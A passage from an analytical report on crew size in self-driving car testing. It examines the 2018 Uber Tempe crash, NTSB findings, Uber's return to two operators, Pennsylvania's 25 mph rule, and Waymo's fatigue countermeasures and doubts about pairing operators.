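| Partner says "pedestrian" | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Operator looks up, understands and brakes fully | 1.0 s | 1.5 s | 2.0 s |
| Total | 2.0 s | 3.0 s | 4.0 s |
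| Result if the partner begins to notice 3.9 s before impact | Car stops | Car hits at about 18 mph | No braking before impact |
| Result if the partner begins to notice 4.9 s before impact | Car stops | Car stops | Car hits at about 18 mph |

One extra second changes the outcome for two of the three crews, so it matters when the partner could first have seen Herzberg. The view from the driver's seat was clear from the moment the ADS first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact. But the NTSB doubted that even an attentive driver would have seen her that early, citing eye-movement studies which found that drivers in a curve tend to look only at their own lane. A passenger doesn't have to follow the lane and might look around more freely.

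How soon a partner could have seen Herzberg also depends on the lighting. In the dashcam video, she becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact, which would have left a partner 0.9 second to get the car braking, too little for even the quick crew. But investigators who visited the site at night found it considerably brighter than the video suggests. Four days after the crash, a police officer drove the same SUV toward a similarly dressed colleague with a bicycle and saw her from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew to look for somebody, so the test doesn't show that a partner on a routine lap would have seen Herzberg from that distance.

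A second operator in the old tagger role might have been looking at the laptop instead of the road, and a bright screen makes it harder to see in the dark. Ryan Kelley remembered some taggers as lookouts, but they watched the sidewalks. This stretch of N. Mill Avenue has no sidewalks, and Herzberg came from the median, on the driver's side of the car.

Uber had asked co-pilots to call out road signs and help navigate, and those duties might have helped here. The speed limit rose about ten seconds before impact, and the car was due to turn right at the intersection about 400 feet beyond the crash site. A co-pilot doing the job properly would have had reason to look through the windshield and talk to the operator during those ten seconds. A remark about the speed limit or the turn might also have made the operator look up, although she began her last glance down about four seconds after the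 speed limit changed.

A partner could also have reacted to the operator looking down, rather than to the pedestrian. The operator's last glance began about 6 seconds before impact. Suppose the partner had noticed after two seconds and taken half a second to say "eyes up". If the operator then needed half a second to raise her head and 1.5 seconds to see Herzberg and brake, she would have been braking 1.5 seconds before impact, in time to stop under the idealized limit. This could have worked even if the partner couldn't see a pedestrian in the dark, but only if the partner still minded such glances after dozens of them on the same trip.

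Raj Rajkumar, who leads autonomous vehicle research at Carnegie Mellon University, was more optimistic. Days after the crash, he told CityLab that Herzberg's death might have been avoided if the operator had seen her even half a second earlier, and he saw the lack of a second pair of eyes as a problem. The timings that the NTSB later published suggest that half a second was too little to avoid hitting her. The operator looked up about a second before impact and began to steer almost at the moment of impact, so she took roughly a second to respond. Had she looked up half a second sooner and braked fully instead, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 32 mph. She needed to look up about a full second sooner to have a chance of stopping. But Rajkumar claimed only that the death might have been avoided, and a person is more likely to survive a slower impact.

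Volvo's collision warning, which Uber had switched off, would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. A partner in the average crew who started to notice Herzberg as the car left the curve would have finished giving a warning 2.4 seconds before impact. On these assumptions, a second operator would have warned the driver about as early as Volvo's system, but less reliably.

### Company

A partner might also have kept the operator alert by talking to her. The crash doesn't fit the usual argument for a second operator, that one helps most when the driver is tired late in a shift. This operator had been driving for about 45 minutes and had seven hours available for sleep the night before. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue.

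She may well have been bored, though. She had completed the loop 73 times with the ADS on since her training. If she turned to the show because she had nobody to talk to, a partner would have removed that reason. But nobody knows whether that was why, and people also look at their phones when they're with others.

### What the NTSB concluded about crew size

Two of the NTSB's 19 findings concern the removal of the second operator. In the first, the NTSB accepted that the tablet had made the work simpler but found that removing the second operator "increased the task demands on the sole operator" and reduced the safety redundancies that would have minimized the risks of testing on public roads. In the next, it noted that Uber could have checked its operators' behavior on video but rarely did, and that removing the second operator made the effects of this poor oversight worse.

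The board did not state in either finding that a second operator would have prevented the crash. It did find that the operator, had she been attentive, would likely have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Its findings on the second operator cover only the risks of testing and the quality of supervision, and the evidence supports little more than that.

The statement of probable cause does not mention the cut from two operators to one. It attributes the crash to the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It lists as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency, all resulting from a poor safety culture. It also lists Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and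 Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

In its report, the board considered the removal of the second operator "even more significant" because Uber had already disabled Volvo's collision systems and limited how hard its own software could brake. By March 2018, the one remaining operator was nearly the only safeguard.

Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, went further in a separate statement, applying the term "automation complacency" to Uber's managers as well as to the operator. He thought the company decided it could do without a dedicated observer because the tests were going so well and tagging had become easier. Uber did not tell investigators that the tests' success was a reason, but Eric Meyhofer's remark to investors about the cars' improvement supports Landsberg's reading.

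### A predictable lapse

Green agrees with nearly all of the board's analysis but not with its conclusion. The board accepted that people are very poor at monitoring reliable automation and that Uber had given the operator that task. Green asks why the board then named her as the probable cause and Uber only as a contributor. He thinks no single person could watch the same monotonous road with full attention for 73 laps, so Uber should have planned for a lapse.

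He suggests that transport safety agencies use "probable cause" as a technical term for whatever happened last, usually the last person who could have changed the outcome. He prefers to ask who had the most time and knowledge to prevent the death. Uber had years and large resources, while the operator had a few seconds to act. He also lists removing the co-pilot among the Uber decisions that made matters worse.

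In the board's defense, federal rules bar it from assigning blame, and it criticized Uber at length. But Green is right that most people will read "probable cause" as blame. Prosecutors later charged the operator. Green thinks this was wrong because some normal drivers would also have hit Herzberg.

His argument is less convincing about the phone. Nobody can will their mind not to wander after an hour of uneventful driving, but this operator set up a phone before she left the garage, against a rule that she knew. The 72 safe laps presumably made the phone seem harmless, but a company can still reasonably expect an employee to resist a phone more easily than a wandering mind. A partner can also stop deliberate phone use more easily than notice that a colleague is daydreaming with her eyes on the road.

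If lapses are as predictable as Green believes, a second operator would have them too. If a partner had looked away from the road as often as the operator did, 34 percent of the time, and had done so independently, nobody would have been watching for about 12 percent of the time (0.34 × 0.34). Two bored people on the same loop are unlikely to look away independently, because a conversation or a video can distract both at once. If they had always looked away together, the figure would have stayed at 34 percent.

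## Uber's return to two operators and Pennsylvania's rule

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the Tempe crash. It resumed nine months later, on December 20, 2018, only in Pittsburgh and with two people in every car. Billington (2018), in *Uber’s self-driving cars to return to public roads following Arizona fatality*, reported that Uber ran two Volvo SUVs, without passengers, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

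### The new crew

Uber now called its operators "mission specialists". According to the NTSB, the one in the driver's seat had to watch the road and the ADS and take control in an emergency, but no longer had to tag events. The one in the passenger seat did the tagging and also had to "act as a redundant monitor of the environment and ADS operation", in case the driver missed something.

| | Event tagger, until autumn 2017 | Passenger-seat mission specialist, from December 2018 |
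|---|---|---|
| Tagging | Typed notes on a laptop | Still the tagger |
| Watching the ADS | Followed the car's path and pointed out abnormal driving | Monitors how the ADS operates |
| Watching the road | Called out road signs; some looked for hazards, but Uber didn't list this as a duty | Looks for hazards as an official duty |
| Speaking to the driver | Had to, for signs and navigation; the NTSB lists no training in it | Trains in communication with the driver |
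| Uber's account of the safety role | None, according to its spokeswoman in March 2018 | Backs up the driver and helps them stay alert |

On paper, the biggest change is the duty to look for hazards. Watching the sidewalk was optional for a tagger but part of a mission specialist's job.

The change may have been smaller in practice. The *Public Safety Officials and First Responders’ Guide* (2019) from Uber ATG, Uber's self-driving unit, describes the co-pilot as "monitoring and annotating the behavior of the self-driving system via a laptop". That is almost exactly the old tagger's job, and it doesn't include watching the road. But the NTSB describes the co-pilot tagging on the car's tablet. Uber may have simplified the description for outsiders, or the equipment may have changed during the year. If the laptop was still there, the co-pilot, as the redundant monitor, had the same reason to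 look down as before.

The driver's job changed. The tablet gave directions and showed whether the ADS was on, but it needed no input from the driver while the car was moving, and it automatically limited its functions above 5 mph. Uber's safety report of November 2018, as quoted in AASHTO Journal's *Uber Issues Safety Report in Hopes of Restarting Driverless Vehicle Testing*, gives the example of a blocked road, where the driver takes manual control and the co-pilot reports the blockage, tasks that both fell to the lone operator in Tempe.

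### Uber's reasons for pairing

Uber published the 70-page report to help win approval to test again. Brad Templeton, who had earlier advised Uber's self-driving unit, reviewed it in *Notes on Uber's "Please take us back" safety plan* on his blog, Brad Ideas. He found most of it to be a basic description of how any company builds a self-driving car, but noted that Uber conceded it had been wrong to go down to one operator.

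Lesh, a company representative, gave the trade publication Automotive World this reason for having a second person: "They can work with each other to maintain alertness". This is closer to the former operators' view of the job than to the spokeswoman's. It is also narrower than the NTSB's "redundant monitor", because a partner can keep a driver awake without spotting a pedestrian.

Lesh added that Uber had rewritten the job description to attract more technical people who better understand how the cars behave. This could help a two-person crew in particular, because a co-pilot who knows that the software tends to misjudge cyclists at a certain junction can warn the driver before the car gets there. An early warning avoids the delay that is the main weakness of a call-out.

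Uber did not explain why two was the right number, and Templeton doubted that anyone had worked it out. He wrote that almost every company had settled on two because a car has two front seats. A developer could put two more people in the back to watch the left and right sides on screens showing the view from the roof, or have several people in a chase car watch live video. He thought this would be overkill, since it would cost a lot and take up seats that companies want for demonstrations. But he is right that the number came from the layout of the car, so the industry's habit does not show how much a second or third person adds.

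### What else changed

Uber changed much more than crew size between the crash and its return. The table lists the changes most likely to affect whether a test car hits someone.

| | March 2018 | December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Top test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking | Off whenever the ADS was on | On |
| ADS in an emergency | Held off braking for one second; didn't brake hard if it could only soften the impact | Brakes at once, even if it can only soften the impact |
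| Pedestrians outside crosswalks | ADS didn't expect them to cross | ADS considers that they might cross |
| Camera facing the driver | Recorded video that managers seldom reviewed | Chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds, and sends a report to a supervisor |
| Time at the wheel | Up to 10 hours, with a break required after 4.5 | Up to 4 hours per shift, with a break required after 2 |
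| Training in working as a pair | Not among the topics the NTSB lists | Part of the course |
| Phone rule | In a longer policy booklet | A separate document that each operator signs |

Uber also created a safety department that did not answer to the people running the tests. The company began doing the random drug tests it had often skipped before, and any employee could now ask to halt testing over a safety concern.

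Several of these changes could have prevented Herzberg's death without a second person. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software and found that the car would have recognized her as a pedestrian 290 feet away, begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash its engineers knew in detail, so the result probably overstates how well the software would perform. But Volvo's separate simulation of its own braking system gave a similar result in most cases.

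The speed limit alone would have given any crew much more time. At 25 mph a car covers 36.7 feet per second, so it would have taken 6.6 seconds to cover the 243 feet between the end of the curve and the place where Herzberg died. With the braking force that the Tempe police measured, the crew could have braked as late as about 0.6 second before reaching her and still stopped. They would have had 6.0 seconds to notice her, speak and respond, compared with 2.8 seconds at the original speed. Even the slow crew in the earlier example, which needed 4.0 seconds, would have stopped in time, and so would an attentive driver alone.

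The new camera overlaps most with the second person. Neither Uber nor the NTSB gave its exact setting, but if it chimed after an operator had looked away for three seconds, it would have sounded seven times in the last three minutes before the Tempe crash. During the operator's final glance away, it would have sounded about three seconds before impact. If she had taken half a second to look up and another 1.5 seconds to see Herzberg and brake, she would have started braking one second before impact and hit Herzberg at about 13 mph. In the earlier example, a partner who said "eyes up" after 2.5 seconds, half a second before the chime, gave her just enough time to stop.

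But the camera would probably have done more good earlier in the trip. It would have alerted a supervisor to the operator's 26.5-second glance 23 minutes before the crash. Uber described the system as a coaching tool, so the supervisor might not have acted until after the shift. Still, an operator who knows her employer will be told of every long glance has a strong reason to leave her phone in her bag, and a partner in the next seat would give her much the same reason.

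A second operator can get bored or overlook a friend's lapse. A camera avoids both problems, but it can't detect daydreaming. Uber also pointed its camera only at the driver's seat, so nobody checked whether the second operator was paying attention.

Templeton also worried that the camera could backfire. He wrote that nobody can pay constant attention, and that employees who feel watched sometimes look for ways around the system. He suggested letting drivers take short "eye breaks" at safe moments, after warning the co-pilot to keep watch, with no report to headquarters unless a driver fell below a realistic standard. This would give the co-pilot a job that a camera can't do, but a co-pilot who saw a hazard during a break would still have to get the driver to look up and brake.

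The four-hour limit makes a second operator less expensive. When one person could drive for ten hours, a second operator added a full wage. Under the new limit, a car that is out for eight hours needs two qualified drivers anyway. If they swap seats every two hours, each drives for four hours and rides for four. The company then gives up only the other work the relief driver would have done while riding. However, a relief driver who has spent two hours watching the road isn't fully rested. The NTSB did not report whether Uber's crews swapped seats.

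### Why nobody can isolate the second person's effect

Uber made these changes together, so any improvement could have come from any of them. A record without deaths in Pittsburgh would not have shown whether the changes worked, either. Two cars driving 40 hours a week at 25 mph cover at most 2,000 miles a week, or about 100,000 a year. Uber's cars had driven roughly three million miles before they killed anyone, a distance that would have taken the Pittsburgh cars about 30 years. Several years without a death would therefore have been likely with either one operator or two.

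Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who specializes in self-driving car safety, argued in Safe Autonomy's *Uber ATG Safety Report* (2018) that crashes are too rare to show how well a test crew is working, but lapses of attention are common enough to measure. He thought Uber's report was perhaps the most thorough of its kind so far, but he wanted figures from Uber and every other company on how often mission specialists became distracted. Without them, he wrote, outsiders would learn whether human supervision was working only when a crash made the news.

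The new camera could have produced such figures for both kinds of crew. Suppose lone operators set off the chime twice an hour and drivers with a partner set it off once. Twenty hours of driving with each kind of crew would produce about 40 chimes for lone operators and 20 for drivers with a partner, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. Because operators differ, Uber would have had to put the same people in both arrangements and drive more hours than that. A closed course would have avoided exposing the public to the weaker arrangement, but operators might behave differently there, knowing that nobody can walk out in front of them.

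In a single finding, the NTSB concluded that Uber's second operator and real-time monitoring together begin "to address the oversight deficiencies that contributed to the crash". It did not say how much each measure helped. It treated the second person as a form of oversight for otherwise unwatched operators, and made no claim about how many more hazards two people would catch.

Transport Topics' *NTSB Calls Uber's Fatal Crash a Lesson for All Automated Vehicle Testing* reports that NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt praised Uber at the November 2019 hearing for significantly improving its safety culture. He asked other developers whether they too were building a safety management system, a company-wide process for finding and controlling risks, and told them, "You do not have to have the crash first." The board recommended that Uber finish its system, which the company expected to take until about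 2024. None of the board's six recommendations called for two people in a test car.

### Pennsylvania's rule

The Pennsylvania Department of Transportation (PennDOT) asked for two people in self-driving test cars. When Uber was testing in Pittsburgh before the crash, the state had no guidance on such testing, although its vehicle code required a driver to be inside the car. In April 2018, less than a month after Herzberg's death, PennDOT published an oversight plan. Occupational Health & Safety's *PennDOT Implements Automated Vehicle Safety Oversight Plan* (2018) lists what the department asked of others, including a mandatory federal safety checklist and independent certification of the cars.

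PennDOT then rewrote its policy after, by its count, roughly 40 hours of discussions with the companies doing the testing. Members of the task force that wrote the policy told the NTSB that the Tempe crash and the way Uber had been testing significantly influenced them.

PennDOT's *Automated Vehicle Testing Guidance* (July 23, 2018) sets out the rule on crew size. A company testing on roads with a posted limit of 25 mph or less needed one trained driver and an approved safety plan. On faster roads it also needed a "secondary safety associate" in the front passenger seat. A company that wanted to use a lone driver on those roads had to show PennDOT a plan for "enhanced performance driver training".

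The posted speed limit, rather than the car's actual speed, determined whether a test car needed a second operator. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, described the rule as applying to a car traveling faster than 25 mph, but a car moving slowly in traffic on a 35 mph road also needed the second person. Companies could therefore plan crews by route, and inspectors could check them without measuring the car's speed.

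PennDOT defined the secondary safety associate as someone who qualifies as a safety driver and is there to provide "support, guidance, relief or other support services". This person had to complete the same training program as the driver. The definition doesn't mention watching the road, and it leaves the details to each company's safety plan. A developer could have complied by using an old-style event tagger, as long as the tagger was a qualified driver.

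The guidance went further than Uber by requiring a way of switching off the ADS that was "easily accessible" to the person in the passenger seat as well as to the driver. Uber's 2019 guide lists four ways to switch it off, all on the driver's side: pressing the accelerator, pressing the brake, turning the wheel, or holding both paddles on the wheel. A co-pilot could presumably lean across and turn the wheel, but that is a poor way to respond to an emergency. Giving the co-pilot a button wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because switching off the ADS without warning leaves the car to a driver who may not be ready. A second brake pedal, like a driving instructor's, would let the co-pilot stop the car directly, but the two people might act against each other.

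A 25 mph threshold makes physical sense. With the braking force measured in Tempe, a car needs about 23 feet to stop from 25 mph and 74 feet from 45 mph, and people are more likely to survive a slower impact. But a low speed doesn't make a lapse in attention less likely. A driver on a slow one-mile loop may well get more bored than one on a faster, more varied route, and many people walk on slow city streets. PennDOT in effect accepted that a lone operator would sometimes miss something at 25 mph, and relied on the low speed to limit the harm.

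The guidance was voluntary, although Automotive Fleet reported that the state's transportation secretary, Leslie Richards, expected every company to comply. All six companies testing in Pennsylvania in 2019 had applied for authorization, and PennDOT sent every application back for more documents or clarification before approving it. All six used two operators.

The use of two operators doesn't show that the rule worked, since most developers already used pairs. PennDOT didn't require a second operator on slow roads, but Uber had one there anyway, which the NTSB thought could be considered cautious. The rule may have mattered more as a barrier to dropping the second operator. On Pennsylvania's faster roads, a company that wanted to copy Uber's 2017 switch to one operator would have had to ask PennDOT first.

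### Training in place of a partner

The single-driver option treats extra training as a possible replacement for a second person. Koopman objected in an earlier post on Safe Autonomy (2018) that it was unclear what the training would consist of and whether more of it would make solo testing safe. PennDOT did not define the extra training. The ordinary safety plan already had to cover distraction, fatigue, hazard perception, sudden emergencies and the divided attention that the job demands, so it is hard to see what extra training could add except more hours on the same topics or better car handling.

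Training can replace part of what a partner does. A driver who knows how the software usually behaves can decide more quickly whether a mistake is dangerous, and a practiced driver brakes harder. If a pedestrian appears one second ahead, this helps more than a partner's call-out, which would come too late. Training also helps on every shift, whether or not the driver gets along with a partner.

Training does much less for an operator's attention than for skills such as emergency braking. The Tempe operator had completed Uber's whole course and knew its rule against using a phone. The NTSB ruled out her experience and her knowledge of the automated driving system as factors in the crash. She needed somebody to notice that she wasn't looking at the road, and more practice at emergency braking would not have helped with that. Air traffic controllers, who have far more training than any test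 operator, can become complacent too.

Uber's new course required at least 30 hours of instruction, including emergency maneuvers and defensive driving, before a specialist could operate a test car, and specialists had to recertify every year. This looks like a plan that PennDOT might have accepted for a lone driver, but Uber also added the second person and the camera. Even the course Uber gave before the crash, which lasted three weeks and used motorized dummies, might have looked "enhanced" to a reviewer who saw only the plan. The guidance asked for evidence of a training plan, not for evidence that its graduates stayed attentive when alone.

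### Crew size in other rules

Pennsylvania was unusual in addressing crew size at all. The NTSB compared it with two other states in 2019:

| | Permit to test with an operator on board | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Voluntary, but every company had one | On roads above 25 mph, unless the lone driver had enhanced training |
| California | Mandatory | Not among the conditions the NTSB lists |
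| Arizona | None | Not required |

California had issued 62 permits for testing with an operator by January 2019. The state required special training and an operator who was either driving or actively monitoring the car. In Illinois, a program that began in October 2018 required a driver behind the wheel at all times, according to AASHTO Journal. Federal guidance suggested that states consider requirements for test drivers but gave no examples.

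Seventeen days before the crash, Arizona's governor signed an order that required a company to declare in writing, before testing an empty car, that the car could bring itself to a safe stop if its ADS failed. A company with one person on board didn't have to make this declaration, and Uber never did. The state thus treated a lone operator as a sufficient safeguard, whatever that operator was doing. Arizona suspended Uber after the crash but hadn't changed these requirements by November 2019, so another developer could still legally test a car at 45 mph with a lone operator.

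Pennsylvania has since moved toward allowing driverless cars. Act 130, passed in 2022 and in effect since July 2023, made PennDOT the state's only regulator of self-driving vehicles and directed it to write new guidelines, which cover driverless operation. The 2018 rule dates from a time when every car had to have a driver, and it may not have survived this change. The two policies could coexist, though, since a state might reasonably require two people in a car until its ADS is proven and then let it run empty.

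The NTSB wanted states to take a different approach. It recommended that Arizona require each developer to submit a plan for managing operator inattentiveness, and that a group of experts judge the plan before granting a permit. A developer could meet this requirement with a second operator, a camera, shorter shifts or some combination. A rule on the number of operators is cruder but much easier to enforce, since a police officer can check it at a traffic light, whereas a plan that looks excellent on paper may not work in the car.

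Regulators would need data from the cars to choose between these approaches. PennDOT already collected a form from every company twice a year. The form covered miles driven, types of road, counties, and the numbers of employees, new jobs and new buildings, but not how many people were in each car, how often they took over or how often the driver looked away.

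## Waymo and other developers

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. In June 2018, three months after the Tempe crash, a Chrysler Pacifica minivan it was testing on a freeway near its office in Mountain View, California, drifted out of its lane and hit the median. The operator was alone, as in Tempe, and the van apparently crashed because he had fallen asleep. Nobody was injured.

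### The Mountain View crash

The Information broke the story months later, and Quartz's *Waymo's self-driving car crashed because its human driver fell asleep* relays the account of The Information's sources. The operator seemed to doze off about an hour into the drive. He touched the accelerator, which switched off the ADS, and a bell rang to signal that the van was in manual mode. He did not respond to the bell or to a second alert, and woke only when the van hit the median. He then turned around and drove back to the office. He no longer works for Waymo.

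Waymo confirmed only part of this. In a report to California regulators, quoted in Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Self-Driving Car Crashed After Driver Dozed Off Back In June*, Waymo wrote that the driver "disengaged from autonomous mode and let the vehicle drift out of its lane", and that the van had moderate damage to its tire and bumper. Waymo did not mention sleep in either passage or in its press statement, which is printed in Leftlane News' *Waymo driver falls asleep, crashes car*, and its words would fit a driver who was awake and looking at a phone. The sleep, the hour at the wheel, the foot on the pedal and the missed alerts all come from The Information's sources, at least one of whom said they had seen a video.

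Waymo's next steps make the sources' account more believable. It put two operators instead of one in each car on night shifts, according to Quartz. Bosnjak, in *Newly reported Waymo crash shows 'a huge risk' of human error*, adds that its operators in Phoenix worked in pairs to make such accidents less likely. By late November Waymo had extended the pairs to day shifts and was installing cameras aimed at drivers' faces, according to Engadget's *Waymo reportedly returns safety drivers to its autonomous cars* (2018). All of these reports draw on The Information, so they are not independent. They also don't make clear when operators in Phoenix began working in pairs. Perhaps only the night crews there did so at first.

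Days after the Tempe crash, Waymo told Jalopnik (*Almost Everyone Uses Two People For Testing Autonomous Cars Except Uber*) that it had used single drivers since 2015, but only in cars with validated hardware and software. It used two people when the hardware, software, driver, city or type of road was new. This rule bases crew size on how likely the car is to make a mistake. In Mountain View, though, the software apparently made no mistake, and a driver with nothing to correct for an hour is more likely to doze off.

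At a company meeting after the crash, someone asked whether drivers were spending too long on the road and was told that they could take a break whenever they wanted. But most drivers were contractors earning $20 to $25 an hour, and Bosnjak reports that they were not inclined to take many breaks, even though managers had been told not to judge them on mileage. This policy also depends on drivers recognizing when they are tired.

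### Sleep and phones

A second operator can deter phone use just by being there, because using a phone is a choice. Dozing off is involuntary, so a partner has to prevent it or notice it happening. The first signs are slow blinks and a fixed stare, which are much harder to see from the side at night than a phone in a colleague's hand.

Tiredness may be easier to prevent, since a partner can keep the driver talking, but it is more likely than a phone habit to affect both people at once. Two operators on the same night shift have usually been awake for about the same time and are on the same dull road, and the one in the passenger seat has even less to do.

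The alerts in the van would also have worked better with two people. The car in Tempe gave no alert until a fifth of a second before impact, but the van in Mountain View sounded two while its only operator was asleep. A partner who was awake would have heard the bell, seen that nobody was steering, and either shouted or reached for the wheel.

A second operator may well have had time to take the wheel. If the van was doing 65 mph, or 95 feet per second, and drifting toward the median at an angle of one degree with 10 feet to go, it would have moved sideways at about 1.7 feet per second and reached the median in 6 seconds. A partner who took two seconds to understand the bell and one to grab the wheel could have kept the van on the road. Waking the driver might have taken longer, and a person who has just woken steers badly. The speed, angle and distance are assumptions, and at three degrees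 the van would have hit the median in 2 seconds.

Leftlane News blamed the crash entirely on the driver because he had overridden a working system, but the van's design let a sleeping man take control by touching the accelerator. A developer could make the ADS harder to switch off, but a driver facing a real emergency would then have to wait for control.

### Waymo's fatigue program

In 2012 and 2013, Google let employees who hadn't worked on its self-driving project try an early version of what became Waymo's technology, which drove within a freeway lane. They had two hours of training and knew that Google was monitoring them. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, published by Waymo in August 2022) reports that videos showed people using personal devices, taking their hands off the wheel for long periods and, in some cases, sleeping for extended periods.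 Every participant was clearly inattentive at some point. Waymo cites this experience as one reason it chose to develop cars that need no human driver.

Sessions longer than 30 minutes were six times as likely to contain careless behavior as sessions shorter than 15 minutes (66 percent against 11 percent). Part of that gap exists because a longer drive leaves more time for a lapse. If a ten-minute session has an 11 percent chance of a lapse and the risk stays constant, a 40-minute session has a 37 percent chance (1 − 0.89⁴). At that rate, sessions would have to last about an hour and a half to reach 66 percent. Unless the long sessions were about that long, people probably became more careless as they went on.

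*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) mentioned a fatigue program for the company's operators. The 2022 report recommends twenty fatigue countermeasures for use before, during and after a drive, whether there are one or two people in the car. Because these are recommendations, they are not a reliable guide to what happened on every shift.

Operators rate their sleepiness on a nine-point scale when they start or resume driving. A rating of 6 ("some signs of sleepiness") or higher prompts them to consider a break and then rate themselves again. Supervisors are not supposed to use the ratings to judge performance, since that would encourage operators to claim they were alert.

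During the drive, a camera tracks the operator's eyes and head. If it detects drowsiness or distraction, the car can sound a tone, vibrate the seat and flash a light. It can also send the video to several people elsewhere, who each rate the operator's drowsiness on a five-level scale. They also check on operators whom the camera hasn't flagged, and they can't tell which ones it has, so its judgment doesn't influence theirs. If they see serious fatigue, a supervisor contacts the operator, suggests a break or, in a bad case, sends someone to collect the operator and the car.

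A remote rater has some advantages over a partner in the next seat, including a view of the operator's face. The rater also doesn't share the operator's hours and boredom in the car, although watching videos of drivers is monotonous too. But a rater can't grab the wheel, and a warning relayed through a supervisor is too slow when the van is already drifting.

### Waymo's doubts about the second operator

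After Mountain View, Favaro and colleagues at Waymo wrote that a second operator is "not a sufficient guard against fatigue" without other measures. They gave four reasons, based on early investigations and on sessions in which operators talked about the job.

- The partner sits beside the driver and faces forward, so can't see the driver's face clearly, and may be busy with other work.
- Operators were proud of not looking tired in front of a colleague and reluctant to report one they liked. They also tended to time their extra breaks to suit their partner's needs instead of their own.
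- Drivers who had a partner took less responsibility for noticing their own fatigue. They assumed that all was well until the partner spoke up.
- The partner also gets tired, especially if watching the driver is their only task.

The third reason comes closer than anything else in the developers' accounts to the social loafing described at the start. It differs slightly because the driver relies on the partner to judge the driver's own condition, not to watch the road.

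Waymo published no counts to support these points, and it had a motive to find fault with pairs because using one operator would save money. But the first point follows from the layout of the car, and the second is familiar from many workplaces. Favaro and colleagues also recommend that new operators work with a partner first and go solo only after an assessment, and that operators with frequent or severe fatigue undergo another assessment before going solo. This suggests that Waymo thinks a partner makes some difference to a tired driver.

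Solo work is also limited to certain software releases, as in Waymo's 2018 rule. Some industry guidance suggests that test drivers may need less specialized training for late-stage prototypes than for early ones, which is one assumption behind such rules. Favaro and colleagues caution that this may not hold for fatigue and complacency, since a better prototype gives the driver less to do.

The transport company Transdev advertised for a safety driver in Phoenix who could operate a vehicle "alone" for six to eight hours a day, according to NZ Herald. Transdev said it used cameras to detect how attentive drivers were and encouraged tired ones to ask for a replacement.

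### Small tasks for a lone operator

Waymo's program also gives operators more to do. In Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?*, Francesca Favaro suggested, among other things, giving operators a small task during long periods of inactivity, such as pushing a button on the steering wheel.

According to the 2022 report, the car's software tracks the time or distance since the operator last interacted with the car. If the gap is too long, the software might play a recorded question about the current driving conditions, which the operator answers by pressing a particular button on the steering wheel. The timing varies so that experienced operators can't predict it. One missed or wrong answer can trigger another question. A second can bring in support staff, who may talk to the operator, turn on the video or have the car pulled over. Operators who have recently missed questions can get them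 more often. Operators may ignore any question if they need to concentrate on the road.

At first sight this repeats Uber's mistake, because Uber gave its lone operators an extra task and they had to look down to do it. The details differ in ways that matter:

| | Uber's tablet, 2017–18 | Waymo's in-car questions, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Icons on a screen beside the wheel | Spoken |
| Response | A tap on the screen | A button on the steering wheel |
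| Timing | Right after a takeover or an unusual event | After a quiet period |
| Purpose | Data for engineers | Keeping the operator alert and checking on them |
| If the operator doesn't respond | Prompt disappears after ten seconds | Another question, then a person steps in |

Drivers can answer Waymo's questions without looking away from the road, and questions about the road give them a reason to look at it. Waymo also asks questions when the risk of boredom is high, not just after a takeover.

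The software's questions can still distract a driver. Favaro and colleagues cite research showing that drivers can have their eyes on a threat and their hands on the wheel and still not understand that they must act. A driver working out which button to press may be in that state for a second or two. The questions also improve alertness only briefly, so the software has to repeat them. Favaro and colleagues acknowledge that most of the research on such countermeasures concerns work other than monitoring advanced automation. Waymo published no comparison of operators with and without the questions.

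Waymo also counts tagging as useful stimulation. The report lists commenting on the drive aloud, labeling objects and rating how well the car drives as optional tasks for operators. If an operator has done any of these recently, there is less need for the software to prompt them with a question. The work that Uber once gave to a second person can therefore help a driver who has too little to do. Commenting aloud seems safe enough, but labeling objects might not be if it requires a screen.

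These questions replace some of what a partner does. Like conversation, they give the driver something to respond to, and the system detects when the driver doesn't answer, as a partner would. But they don't provide a second person who can see a pedestrian or reach the wheel.

Waymo's program also addresses accidental touches on the pedal. After the first alert that control has passed to the driver, the software may sound another if the driver has done nothing before or after the change. If the driver still doesn't respond, it can alert support staff. In an apparent emergency it may stay silent to avoid distracting a driver who has taken over on purpose. The van in Mountain View had already sounded two alerts, so the newer part is the alert to support staff, which would probably have come too late to keep the van off the median.

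Even an alert driver can make some takeover errors. In October 2018 a Waymo driver in Mountain View saw a car on the left move abruptly toward his lane, took control and swerved right, into a motorcyclist who had just pulled out from behind to pass. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* says that the software had tracked both vehicles and, in a simulation, slowed and moved over slightly within its lane. Waymo ran that simulation itself, on a crash that embarrassed it. Still, the driver reacted quickly to a real danger, and a second operator would hardly have had time to check the right-hand lane and warn him.

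### The second person at other companies

Most other developers used two people in 2018. After the Tempe crash, Jalopnik contacted all 52 companies with a permit to test in California, and most of those that replied described a driver and a second person who monitored the software. Jalopnik didn't say how many replied, and companies that sent people out alone had good reason not to respond that week. Ford, which worked with the startup Argo AI, also described its crews in its safety report, according to Automotive Fleet. Claims Journal (2018) covered Zoox, another startup.

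| Developer | What the second person did | Lookout, software operator or both |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise (General Motors) | Watched the road and a display of what the car had detected, wrote down the driver's comments, spoke to the back office | Both |
| Ford and Argo AI | Monitored the ADS on a laptop | Software operator |
| Toyota | Monitored a display of what the car detected, in constant conversation with the driver | Mainly software operator |
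| Nissan | Monitored and operated the system from the passenger or rear seat | Software operator |
| Zoox | Monitored code | Software operator |
| Waymo, when it used two | Kept the driver alert, by the account of late 2018 | Unclear |

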